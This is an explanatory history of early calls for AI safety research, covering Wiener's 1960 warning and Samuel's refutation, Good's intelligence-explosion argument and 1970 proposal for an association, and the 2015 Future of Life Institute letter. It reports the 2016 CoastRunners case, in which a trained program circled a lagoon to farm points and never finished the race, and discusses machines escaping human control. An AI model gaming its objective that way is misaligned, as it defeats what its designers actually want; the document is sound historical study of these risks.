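# Calls for AI safety research before 2015 and their influence on the later field

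## What early calls for AI safety research asked for

AI safety is research on preventing harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including harm that could follow if people lost control of them. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) dates the organised field to the mid-2010s, but calls for such research began much earlier. The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, about machines that pursue a purpose their makers did not quite intend. Over the next 55 years, computer scientists, philosophers, a novelist and some wealthy businesspeople raised versions of that concern, and many of them asked others to act on it.

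Most early calls for AI safety research achieved little. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1970) proposed an association to deal with the dangers of machines more intelligent than people, but no such association followed. In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded the year before, published the open letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. More than 8,000 people eventually signed it, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk gave $10 million for the research that same month. Good's warning was, if anything, more dramatic, so the force of the warnings cannot explain why only the later call won support.

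### The basic terms

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users actually want. It is only part of AI safety, because a system that faithfully helps its user build a weapon is aligned with that user but dangerous to everyone else. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI able to do most intellectual tasks that people can do. Superintelligence means an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Good called this an "ultraintelligent machine", and he expected an "intelligence explosion", rapid growth in machine intelligence once machines could design better machines. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of some other permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects, such as a world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow.

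Wiener and Good did not call their subject AI safety, and the term's meaning has changed since people began to use it. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) describes an early sense, prominent from the mid-2000s, that centred on keeping a future AGI or superintelligence beneficial. By 2025 the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review written for governments, also treated cyberattacks and disinformation by malicious users as AI safety problems. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend about the widest definition possible, under which a project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI. They think many researchers would accept that definition if asked but would not apply it. They argue that people in the field tend to reserve the label for catastrophes caused by future systems or treat the subject as a branch of safety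 engineering, which leaves work on bias or privacy at the margin.

Who counts as a forerunner depends on the definition of AI safety research. Most of the calls before 2015 concerned loss of control over very capable machines and would qualify on nearly any definition. The 1994 call by the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni dealt with ordinary software that might damage a user's files. That is a harm from AI but not a catastrophe, so the call qualifies only if the definition includes lesser harms.

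### Thought, research, organisations and restraint

A call for research names a danger, as a warning does, but also asks for work. The line between them is blurry, and Wiener's article falls roughly on it, but it helps to look at what a speaker wanted the audience to do next. Before 2015, speakers asked for thought, technical research, an organisation, or restraint in building the machines at all, and one speaker might ask for several of these together.

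The least demanding request was for people to think about the problem. Good hoped that by 1980 people would have "thoroughly discussed" the implications of superhuman machines and the safeguards against them. Few people would refuse such a request, but it is hard to tell whether anyone has fulfilled it.

Before technical research can begin, someone has to define a problem narrow enough for researchers to work on with the computers they have. In 1959, Good wrote that the important thing would be to give machines "the aim of serving human beings". That may well be right, but it would not have given a programmer at the time a specific task. The 2015 letter came with a separate document of research priorities, and its signatories said there were "concrete research directions that can be pursued today."

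An organisation needs a founder and money for salaries, but it can sustain attention to a problem from year to year because its staff are paid to keep working on it, whether or not newspapers still cover it.

The most demanding request was for restraint. Its strong form is usually called relinquishment, a decision not to develop a technology because it is too dangerous. The novelist Samuel Butler proposed something similar in 1863, when he called for the destruction of every machine. Luke Muehlhauser, who in 2012 ran the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit devoted to the dangers of superhuman AI, included Butler's essay and many later texts in a timeline of early ideas in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, published under his online name (lukeprog, 2012). Two of the texts he quotes help explain why restraint is so hard to achieve. A writer named Cade argued in 1966 that any major nation led by a superior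 machine intelligence would soon dominate the world, so some nation was certain to try to build one sooner or later. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in 1988 that humanity had little choice but to press ahead, because without intelligent machines it would eventually fall to a virus, an asteroid or some other accident of nature. A case for relinquishment has to answer both arguments, which a case for more research can do without.

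### Comparing the cases

Calls from such different decades can be compared by what danger the speaker saw, what the speaker asked for, whom the speaker addressed, what reply came, and what later effect can be traced.

A call's audience can help explain its influence. Good published his 1970 proposal in the first issue of the *International Journal of Environmental Studies*, where few people who built computers were likely to see it. A call's immediate reception can also differ from its later effect. The IBM engineer Arthur Samuel replied to Wiener's article with a refutation within months. Yet in 2016, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe were still quoting the article as a clear statement of an unsolved problem.

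Nine calls, or groups of calls, run from 1960 to January 2015:

| When | Who | Main request | Addressed to | State of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Norbert Wiener | Thought | Scientists | A checkers program that learns from play |
| 1965–1970 | I. J. Good | Thought, then an association | Scientists and other academics | Checkers, elementary theorems |
| 1993 | Vernor Vinge, novelist and mathematician | Thought | A NASA-sponsored symposium | Expert systems, past their commercial peak |
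| 1994 | Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni | Technical research | AI researchers | Software agents on the early internet |
| 2000 | Bill Joy, computer scientist | Restraint | Readers of *Wired* | Champion-level chess, little general ability |
| 2000–2014 | Singularity Institute | Technical research, and money for an organisation | Donors and programmers | Statistical learning, then deep learning |
| 2003–2014 | Nick Bostrom and research centres at Oxford and Cambridge | Thought and organisations, later technical research | Academics and donors | The same |
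| 2008–2009 | Panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) | Technical research | AI researchers | Statistical learning, experimental driverless cars |
| 2014–January 2015 | Public figures, then the Future of Life Institute | Technical research | AI researchers and funders | Deep learning, with rapid gains in speech and images |

The last column needs some explanation. When Good (1962) assessed what computers could do in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the available examples were playing checkers and proving elementary theorems. Expert systems, the commercial success of the 1980s, applied rules that programmers had obtained from human specialists. The software agents of the early 1990s carried out tasks for a user, such as finding and moving files over a network. Deep learning trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts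 of data. It became the main approach in much of the field after one such network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012.

Tom Dietterich, president of AAAI (the main US-based scientific society for AI) when the letter appeared, described the same history as a move toward problems with more unknowns. In his account, quoted by Kumar (2015) in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, early research dealt with "known knowns" such as chess, where a program had complete information. From the 1980s, researchers used probabilities to handle "known unknowns". The next step was to handle "unknown unknowns", situations that the designers had never anticipated. On this view, safety research was hard to start in 1960 partly because machines rarely encountered such situations.

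The "AI winter", a slump in funding and confidence, explains why early calls for AI safety research drew little attention in the 1970s and 1980s better than it explains their neglect in the 1960s. *Large Language Model Safety* (2024), which dates the slump to the 1970s and 1980s, says the early warnings drew little attention because researchers thought the risks of autonomous AI were distant. But it also describes how optimistic the first generation was about AI. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, expected machines to do everything a person can do within 20 years, and someone who believed that had strong reason to start Good's association.

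### Resemblance and influence

In 2013 a researcher working for the Singularity Institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), read Wiener's 1960 article and noticed how closely parts of it matched the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder. In a follow-up piece, *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, the researcher wrote that Wiener's concerns "parallel" those of MIRI and Yudkowsky. The word is well chosen. Parallel lines do not meet, and the fact that the overlap came as a surprise suggests that nobody at the institute had been treating Wiener as a founding text. (It is one person's surprise, to be fair, and says little about what Yudkowsky had or had not read.)

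A later idea can resemble an earlier one without descending from it. The philosopher Colin McGinn, in *Convergence, Truth, and History*, compares this to biology, where some traits evolve several times in unrelated animals and others evolve once and are inherited. He adds that when people reach the same belief independently, their agreement is some evidence that the belief is true, but it counts for much less when one of them got the belief from another. Proof that Wiener and Good inspired all the later calls would therefore show that the early calls mattered, but it would also make the agreement among the calls much weaker evidence that they were right.

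At least one early discussion of AGI risk was plausibly independent. The American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner covered the subject at some length in a 2004 book on catastrophes, and MIRI's own blog, as quoted by Timelines Wiki, judged that his analysis "appears to be intellectually independent from the Bostrom-Yudkowsky tradition". The details support that judgement, since Posner worried that machines would become self-aware and decide to stop taking orders from a less intelligent species, while Yudkowsky and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had a different mechanism in mind. Posner may still have been influenced by some of the same fiction as they were, because stories of robots wiping out humanity had been around since Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, from around 1920, and had also appeared in films.

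Quentin Skinner's *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas* (1969) criticized the habit of crediting past writers with "anticipating" doctrines they could not have known. For example, scholars had debated whether Marsilius of Padua, a medieval political writer, held a doctrine of the separation of powers, which grew out of ideas first put forward about two centuries after his death. Skinner also set three strict conditions for any claim of influence: the two doctrines must really be alike, the later writer must have been unable to find the doctrine anywhere else, and independent invention must be improbable. Hardly any link between the calls in the table would meet these conditions, because by 2000 a person worried about superhuman machines could have picked up the idea from Good, from Vinge or from a paperback. A looser standard makes more sense for a history this recent and well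 documented. Some record should show that the later people knew of the earlier call and acted differently because of it.

Citations are the easiest record of influence to find, but they are also easy to misread. Vinge's 1993 essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quotes Good's definition of the ultraintelligent machine at length, so the link there is beyond doubt. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, places the Singularity Institute in the same line by opening with Good's 1965 argument and citing Vinge before it states the institute's aim. Muehlhauser and Helm's paper on machine ethics also cites Good's neglected 1970 proposal, but probably not because the proposal had influenced them, since the institute had already reached its views. Muehlhauser had research assistants searching the old literature for the timeline,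 and when a reader asked what the exercise was good for, he replied that it had not turned up a single good idea that was new to him. The list of forerunners in Critch and Russell's *TASRA* (2023), from Butler and Čapek through Alan Turing to Wiener and Good, likewise shows whom the two researchers honoured in 2023, but not who led them to take up the work.

The same caution applies to larger claims about where the field came from, which conflict. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to philosophers like Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Others came about four decades before them, though the field could still descend from their work. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) places the subject in a much older engineering tradition that includes aircraft structures and drug safety. *Whose Safety?* (2026) follows the critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres,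 who connect the movement's intellectual roots to eugenics through transhumanism and related ideologies. Each account describes a real part of the field's history, and each suits a view about what the field should do now. The engineering account, for example, suits engineers who want AI safety to resemble aviation safety.

The 2015 letter's influence on funding is easier to trace than its influence on ideas. The grants that followed it came to about $7 million and went to 37 research teams, chosen from nearly 300 applicants. Musk explained his donation by saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", and he agreed with them. His statement, made at the time, ties the donation to the letter, but it needs some discounting. The quotation comes from Kumar's announcement for the Future of Life Institute, which was running the grants, and CSER (2015), the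 Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, reported that Musk made the gift after attending a conference the institute had organised. The letter may have settled his decision to donate, but he had been warning about AI in public since 2014.

Influence on careers is harder to judge. Weld signed the 2015 letter, according to the University of Washington's *UW's Calo, Weld advocate research for 'robust, beneficial' artificial intelligence* (2015). Etzioni also signed it, 21 years after his joint call with Weld, as did Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the AAAI panel. The overlap shows that some people remained concerned, or at least willing to sign. Showing that the 1994 paper or the panel had an effect would require an example of someone who changed jobs because of either one.

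Some of the evidence is not public. According to Muehlhauser, many of the ideas that Bostrom and Yudkowsky later developed in print first came up on a mailing list that began in 1991 and belonged to the Extropians, a group of technological optimists. Subscribers had agreed to keep the early discussions private, and opening the archive would require permission from everyone who took part.

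## Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning and Arthur Samuel's refutation

The idea that machines might one day rule people is older than the computer. Samuel Butler explained why he wanted to destroy every machine in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to *The Press* of Christchurch, New Zealand, in June 1863. He described machines as a new kingdom of life, which evolves because people keep the useful ones. Since people also kept giving machines more power to regulate themselves, he expected people to end up as "the inferior race". He did not expect cruelty. The machines would need someone to feed and repair them, so they would treat people about as well as people treat horses and dogs. To anyone who objected that destroying the machines was impossible, Butler answered that this proved people were slaves already. (How seriously he meant it is hard to say. In the same letter he wrote that people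 would like nothing better than "a fertile union between two steam engines".)

In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing made a similar prediction about computers on the BBC radio programme The '51 Society. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing reasoned that thinking machines would soon outstrip people, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. He concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*, but he did not ask anyone to act on this prediction.

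Norbert Wiener explained why a machine built to serve people would harm them, without assuming that the machine wanted anything. Neither of the two men discussed above had said much about this.

### The checkers program

Wiener taught mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He first gave his article as a lecture at the Chicago meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science on 27 December 1959, and *Science* printed it on 6 May 1960. He began by rejecting a belief he attributed to "the man in the street", that nothing can come out of a machine except what someone has put in. He also rejected the conclusion people often drew from it, that they could step in at any time and change what a machine was doing. His main evidence was a program that played checkers.

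In the article, Wiener credited the program only to IBM. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), a short book on cybernetics and religion, he named Arthur Samuel as its author and cited Samuel's paper on it. Samuel, the engineer who set out to refute Wiener, had thus written the program that Wiener's case rested on, and presumably knew better than anyone what it could do.

Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), explained how it chose a move. The program looked a few moves ahead and gave each position it could reach a score. It then worked backwards, assuming that the opponent would always pick the reply that was worst for the program. The score was a weighted sum:

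score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Each f measures some feature of the position, such as the advantage in pieces, and each w is a weight for how much that feature matters. Samuel supplied a list of features that he described as redundant and incomplete, but the program had to find the right weights itself through play.

Changing the weights can change which move the program chooses. Wiener's illustration in the book uses three features: command of the board, mobility and number of pieces. Suppose their weights are 9, 4 and 4. A move that gains three units of pieces scores 12 and beats a move that gains one unit of command, which scores 9. If the program revises the weights to 10, 3 and 2, the same moves score 6 and 10, so it chooses the second. On Wiener's account, a learning machine pauses between games, reviews its record, and raises the weights that went with wins. A trick that works against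 it may therefore stop working a few games later.

Samuel reported that his checkers program needed 8 or 10 hours of machine time to learn to play better than he did. Wiener put the figure at 10 to 20 hours. Wiener also acknowledged that the program was clumsy in the endgame, because it followed the same strategy when the board was nearly empty as when it was full. He added that Samuel, who by his own account was no checkers expert, could beat the program again after some more instruction and practice.

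Wiener concluded from this that such machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. Samuel's checkers program supports a narrower claim, that a person can write every line of a program and still be unable to predict what it will do. Samuel lost some games to it, but he could have switched off the computer at any point, and leaving it on would have done no harm. To show that such machines were dangerous, Wiener needed a reason why the person might not switch them off in time.

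Wiener's reason was that a machine may act faster than people can understand what it is doing. He was willing to grant that people could in principle understand everything a machine did, but he allowed that this might even take generations. A driver who sees a wall too late will hit it even if the brake works. He made the same point with locomotor ataxia, a disease in which patients have sound muscles but cannot stand because they receive no signals about where their legs are. Likewise, an operator may be fully able to stop a machine but not know that it needs stopping.

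### A purpose badly stated

Wiener's plainest example is a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum productivity. The factory makes more bottles than he can sell, and the unsold stock may bankrupt him "before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier". No machine has malfunctioned or rebelled. The owner wanted profit but programmed the factory to maximize output, and he discovered the difference too late. Speed matters less here than Wiener's general argument would suggest, since the owner could have shut the factory on any day of those six months. He didn't because, as in the case of ataxia, he lacked the information.

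Nuclear war made the same problem much worse. Wiener thought it quite likely that someone would use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. A checkers program can learn from thousands of real games, but a machine could not learn nuclear war this way, because the wars needed to train it would probably wipe out humanity first. It would have to learn from war games instead, and someone would have to write down what counted as winning. If those rules did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win "a nominal victory on points" and sacrifice everything else, including national survival.

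A harmless version of this happened in 2016, when OpenAI researchers trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. They wanted the program to win races and assumed it would learn to do so if they rewarded it for points, which players earned by hitting targets along the course. Instead, the program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same few targets repeatedly. It outscored human players while crashing into other boats and never finishing the race.

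Wiener also drew on fairy tales in which magic grants exactly what someone asks for. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. In a passage that people still quote, Wiener concluded that people who use a machine that acts too fast and too irrevocably for them to interfere must be sure that its purpose is the one "which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

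The danger in this passage depends on both a badly stated purpose and a machine that nobody can interfere with. If someone can watch the results and correct the machine, a badly stated purpose does little damage. A machine that nobody can correct may still be all right if its purpose is right. Wiener advised getting the purpose right beforehand but offered no method for doing so.

Wiener had held this view for at least a decade. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* describes an essay he drafted for the *New York Times* in 1949, which the newspaper never printed. In it, he already referred to the monkey's paw and warned that machines will do what we ask and not what we ought to ask.

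Wiener's example of the slave is a separate and weaker argument. A master wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". Wiener imagined a clever Greek philosopher in ancient Rome who ended up running the affairs of a duller owner. As machines grew more capable, he wrote, the dominance of machines that Butler foresaw "comes nearer and nearer". But the Greek had purposes of his own before he was enslaved, whereas the bottle factory has only the purpose its owner programmed, so a reader can accept the factory example and still reject this one. By presenting Butler's prediction alongside the factory example, Wiener made it easy for a critic to answer the prediction without addressing the factory.

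### What he asked scientists to do

Wiener made his request in the last paragraphs, where he turned from fast machines to the slow development of science. Fifty years of science, he wrote, are like a day in a person's life, so a scientist sees only a small part of what the work will lead to. He argued that scientists who believe their work serves human ends must keep re-examining that belief. They should not assume that the faster people put new powers to use, the better, and they should use "the full strength of our imagination" to work out what might happen if people exploited those powers completely.

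In his 1960 warning, Wiener proposed no research programme, institution or rule, and he did not ask for funding. Even scientists who fully agreed with him would have had little to do differently.

Wiener came somewhat closer to a research agenda in *God and Golem, Inc.* He wrote that engineers would have to get used to formulating human purposes, because technical limits had so far protected people from the consequences of formulating them badly. He warned against relying on fail-safe devices, which make a machine fail harmlessly, as when a broken pump empties itself of water instead of exploding. Such a device works against a danger that its designer already understands, but he thought it of very little use against one that nobody has recognised. He also called for an independent study of systems that combine people and machines, though he thought one was already under way.

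Wiener's most practical suggestion concerned translation. Nobody could write down complete rules for what makes a translation good, so he considered a test in which one program translates English into Danish, another translates the result back, and a reader compares the final English with the original. He called this test necessary but not sufficient. He favoured having an expert human translator act as critic and teach the machine through exercises. This looks much like how language models are now trained on people's judgements of their answers. However, Wiener offered it as a way to get decent translations, not as the solution to the problem he had raised about purposes.

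In February 1964, weeks before Wiener died, an interviewer for U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?* asked him whether machines might get the upper hand. He answered that the danger was real and came from "intellectual laziness". He said people needed machines to work out what would happen if they pushed the button in many different circumstances, and above all when not to push it, rather than machines that told them when to push it. He did not think anyone could abolish computers, since people could not unlearn how to build them, but he pointed out that people who make a new weapon need not use it immediately.

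### Samuel's reply

Samuel replied in *Science* on 16 September 1960, four months after Wiener's article. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine does not work by magic and has no will, and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, "as specified in advance", or subsidiary intentions derived from these by rules the programmer also specified. Samuel thought the only people who could disagree were those who believed in magic and those who believed that the human will was an illusion and people were as mechanical as machines.

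Samuel's argument works quite well against Wiener's slave analogy. If a machine has only the purposes its programmer gave it, the comparison with a captive philosopher fails, and so does much of the discussion of Butler. Newspapers covered the dispute in the same terms. Freethink reproduces a 1960 newspaper page with a headline about IBM experts who saw no threat of electronic brains taking over man's world.

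But Samuel's reply does not address Wiener's bottle factory example. Wiener warned that the factory would do what its owner had specified, not that it had a will, and Samuel grants this when he writes "as specified in advance". A machine that carries out the programmer's specification is safe only if the specification matches what the programmer wants.

Samuel's own 1959 paper shows he understood that a learning program improves at whatever task it has, even when the specification does not match what the experimenter wants. His checkers program could not look far enough ahead to determine who would win, so he had it use a substitute, chiefly the relative number of pieces. He noted that if someone reversed the sign of that term in the scoring sum, the program would play "give-away" checkers, trying to lose its pieces, and learning could only make it better at this. The experimenter therefore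 had to fix the sign, which Samuel described as in effect one of the instructions that define the machine's task.

In Samuel's defence, a reversed sign in a checkers program is a trivial problem. The program took about 30 seconds over each move, so the programmer had plenty of time to watch it play and would notice and correct the error within a game or two. Wiener's danger requires both that the machine has the wrong purpose and that nobody can interfere, and here the programmer easily could. An engineer in 1960 who knew such machines could reasonably think that Wiener was frightening people about something that did not exist. But that argument is about what existed in 1960, whereas Samuel claimed that the kind of machine Wiener feared was impossible in principle.

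Samuel and Wiener mostly meant different things when they argued about whether a machine can produce anything that nobody put into it. Samuel meant that everything his checkers program did followed from its instructions. Wiener replied in *God and Golem, Inc.* that this was right "in one sense", but that if Samuel had foreseen all of the program's new habits, he should have had no trouble beating it. Both were correct, but Wiener's point is the one that matters for safety, because people can guard only against what they foresee, and they may not foresee a disaster even if it follows logically from the code.

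Samuel did not change his mind. In 1981 P. R. Masani, a mathematician who was editing Wiener's collected works, had Samuel comment on "The Future of Automatic Machinery", a short paper Wiener wrote in the early 1950s. Samuel (1981) praised that paper as level-headed and contrasted it with Wiener's article in *Science*. In his drafts he wrote that Wiener had later developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation", and that his fears had proved largely unjustified. The surviving computer file holds several versions of the comments, one of which has only "later obsession", and it is unclear which one Masani received. In the covering letter Samuel admitted that he had found it very difficult to disagree with Wiener so much and still write a satisfactory review.

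Wiener's unprinted essay of 1949 came before the paper that Samuel liked, so the dates do not fit the story of a sensible man who later became obsessed. The drafts also show that the two men agreed about more than either acknowledged. Samuel quoted Wiener's earlier view that the danger of machines lay not in an independent will but in "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", and called that conclusion still valid. It is also a fair description of the bottle factory and of what Wiener told his interviewer in 1964.

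Wiener and Samuel disagreed about what follows if the fault is human. Samuel thought Wiener's followers were blaming the computer for people's failings, and doing science and civilization a disservice. Wiener thought a machine would magnify those failings, so people had to take more care over what they told it to do. By 1981, hardly anyone had put a learning machine in charge of anything important, so the fact that the fears had not come true was weak evidence that they were unjustified.

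### Who took it up again

Wiener's first readers took the article as a contribution to a debate about automation. American manufacturers used seven general-purpose digital computers in 1951 and about 7,500 ten years later. The comic poet Felicia Lamport wrote in 1961 that scientists feared the machines would "make mincemeat of Wieners". Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, treats the article as symbolizing the start of a new conception of people and machines, which social critics such as Lewis Mumford and Jacques Ellul developed over the following decade. Mumford feared a "megamachine" that combined technology and bureaucracy, and wanted more room for human intervention in the whole system. The critics were interested in jobs, autonomy and the character of modern society, and did not take up the technical question of how to state a purpose to a machine.

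Computer scientists also seem to have neglected Wiener's warning for about half a century. The later revival had at least two separate sources. One was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where its researcher's surprise in 2013 suggests that people had arrived at the problem independently and only later found Wiener's work.

The other source was Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of a standard AI textbook, who has probably done more than anyone to make the passage famous. Besides his 2016 article with Allan Dafoe, he wrote a technical paper that year with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the lead author, and two others. "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" opens with Wiener's sentence about the purpose put into the machine and turns the problem into a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on what the person wants, but at the start only the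 person knows what that is. The robot therefore does best by learning the person's wishes from what the person does. This is close to the opposite of Wiener's advice to be quite sure of the purpose before starting the machine, since the designers never write the purpose down and the robot starts out unsure of it.

It is harder to establish whether Russell got the problem from Wiener. He was already warning about advanced AI in public in 2014, so quotations from 2016 do not show what first persuaded him. The method also has a separate history. In 1998, Russell proposed that a program could infer goals from observed behaviour, partly as a way to study how people and animals learn. He most likely came to the problem through his own field and found the best short statement of it in Wiener.

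## I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine and his 1970 proposal for an association

In December 1958, a year before Wiener's lecture in Chicago, I. J. Good gave a talk on learning machines at IBM, where Arthur Samuel worked. Good, a statistician with the Royal Naval Scientific Service, had worked with electronic computers for about as long as they had existed. *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, by the filmmaker James Barrat, describes Good's war years at Bletchley Park, the British code-breaking centre, where he was Alan Turing's chief statistician. The two men played chess and talked about machines that might one day think.

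Between that talk and 1970, Good made much the same argument in four texts, but his advice about what to do changed each time.

### From the explosion to the United Nations

*Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good 1959), the printed version of the IBM talk, is mostly about the perceptron, an early neural network designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. Near the end, Good predicted that once somebody had built a good enough machine, perhaps for $100 million, people could set it to work designing a better one, and an "explosion" would occur. People would hand every problem of science and technology to the machines and would no longer need to work. The result might be a utopia or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem, so people had to give the machines the aim of serving humans.

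His definition of learning, given earlier in the talk, helps to show why he thought this aim mattered. He said that an organisation with an aim learns when it changes its procedure, in the light of experience, to pursue that aim better. By that definition, a machine that learns gets better at pursuing its aim but keeps the same aim, so learning will not give it a kinder one, however clever it becomes.

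Good suspected that an artificial brain would be of little use until it was close to the critical size, so people would pass very quickly from having no good machines to having many. He therefore favoured work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, which he thought would "lengthen the transition period" and give people a chance to adapt. This is the closest any of the four texts comes to a research priority chosen for the sake of safety. His suggestion is not obviously right, since the same work might bring the explosion forward, a possibility he did not discuss.

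In 1962 Good edited *The Scientist Speculates*, a collection of half-formed scientific ideas, and included an essay of his own that described the route in more detail. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. With many times the money, people could then build one with the latent intelligence of a baby, and with a little more, one with that of the baby Newton. They would educate this machine, teach it how it worked and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. Good's guess for all this, "for what it is worth", was 1978.

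In the essay, Good also answered the argument Samuel had used against Wiener, that a computer does only what it is programmed to do. This was a cliché at computing conferences, and Good thought it was becoming less convincing now that programs had found some proofs better than those their programmers would have thought of. Some people argued that a machine without feelings could have no motives, but Good answered that a homing missile behaves as if it had a motive.

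As a safeguard, Good proposed in 1962 that there should sooner or later be only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one first, he expected the two machines to hold a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and decide to merge. "Oracles of the world unite!" he added. But machines that could decide to merge, and so bring about a world government, would not obviously be under anyone's control. The United Nations would take charge only after the machines had made that decision without it.

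Barrat dates the idea of an intelligence explosion to Good's 1962 talks, which is too late. The idea is already in the IBM report, and in a note to the 1962 essay Good referred readers to a book review he had published in 1951, the year of Turing's broadcast about machines taking control. Good and Turing had discussed intelligent machines during the war before making related ideas public in 1951, and it may no longer be possible to tell which of them thought of what.

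### The argument and the premise that carries it

The version people quote comes from a paper of more than fifty pages, most of it a theory of how the brain stores meaning. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave about four pages to the machine itself. He defined it as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", and argued from the definition to the explosion in a single sentence. Set out in steps, with one that he left unstated, the argument runs:

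1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than any person could. If people designed the first one, it could design a better machine than itself.
4. Each new machine could improve on its own design in turn, by steps that do not shrink too fast or take too long.
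5. So there would be an intelligence explosion, and machines would leave human intelligence far behind.

The first premise is a definition, and the second is hard to deny. The third follows from them if a better machine is possible at all. The argument depends most on the fourth, that there would "unquestionably" be an explosion, but the first three steps do not establish how large the later improvements would be.

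Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some measure of design skill, and its first redesign raises the score to 150. After that, each machine might be 50 per cent better than the last, or each gain might be half the size of the one before.

| Redesigns | Gains compound | Gains shrink |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 150 | 150 |
| 2 | 225 | 175 |
| 3 | 338 | 188 |
| 5 | 759 | 197 |
| 10 | 5,767 | just under 200 |

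Every machine in both columns is better than the machine that designed it, so the first three steps of the argument hold in both. But only the first column shows an explosion, since the second never reaches 200, no matter how many redesigns follow. The time each redesign takes also matters. If the first takes a year and each later one takes twice as long as the one before, ten redesigns take 1,023 years, and even the progress in the first column would seem slow to anyone living through it.

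Half a century later, Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *New report* (2013), called the returns on reinvested intelligence "the key quantitative issue" and asked whether the process would "die out or blow up". The AAAI panel of 2008–2009 had doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen. The argument still has prominent defenders, and Thorstad (2024) lists Good with the philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom as an advocate of what is now called the singularity hypothesis.

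In the 1962 essay, Good allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but he thought it "odds on" that none existed. If there were one, the hope of explosive progress would rest on specially bred human geniuses. One of the book's editors added a bracketed note after Good's last paragraph, pointing out that some scientific problems, such as those of psychical research, might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time over them. If designing better minds is a problem of that kind, the fourth premise fails.

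In 1965 Good answered an objection from B. V. Bowden, a computer pioneer, who had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains "by the usual method". Good replied that this showed how highly intelligent people could overlook the possibility of an intelligence explosion. He argued that anyone who could build a machine of ordinary intelligence could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He gave no grounds for this estimate, which matters a good deal because his argument applies only once a machine far surpasses people.

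The danger also doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. In the second column, the machines stop at twice the skill of the first machine, but that first machine already far surpassed everyone alive. People would have more time to react but would still have just as much reason to care what the machines were trying to do.

### "The survival of man"

The 1965 paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Barrat observes that people who quote the famous paragraph nearly always omit this sentence, though it changes how the rest reads. Good wanted the machine built soon, and he argued for a large research programme while warning about its product in the same paper.

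Good also estimated the ultraintelligent machine's value in money. An economist had estimated that John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world. Good reasoned that the machine would by definition be worth far more. He suggested a million times as much, a "megakeynes", because it would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely. He doubted that anyone would invest more than a "millikeynes", £100 million, in building it. On those figures, the investment pays even if its chance of success is one in a billion.

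Good estimated the machine's value at a megakeynes, but added in the same sentence that "the sign is uncertain". The value might be enormous and negative, since people might become redundant, but Good went on to discuss chess programs. If the sign is unknown, the size of the estimate alone is no reason to hurry to build the machine. It is a strong reason to find out first whether the machine would be a gain or a loss.

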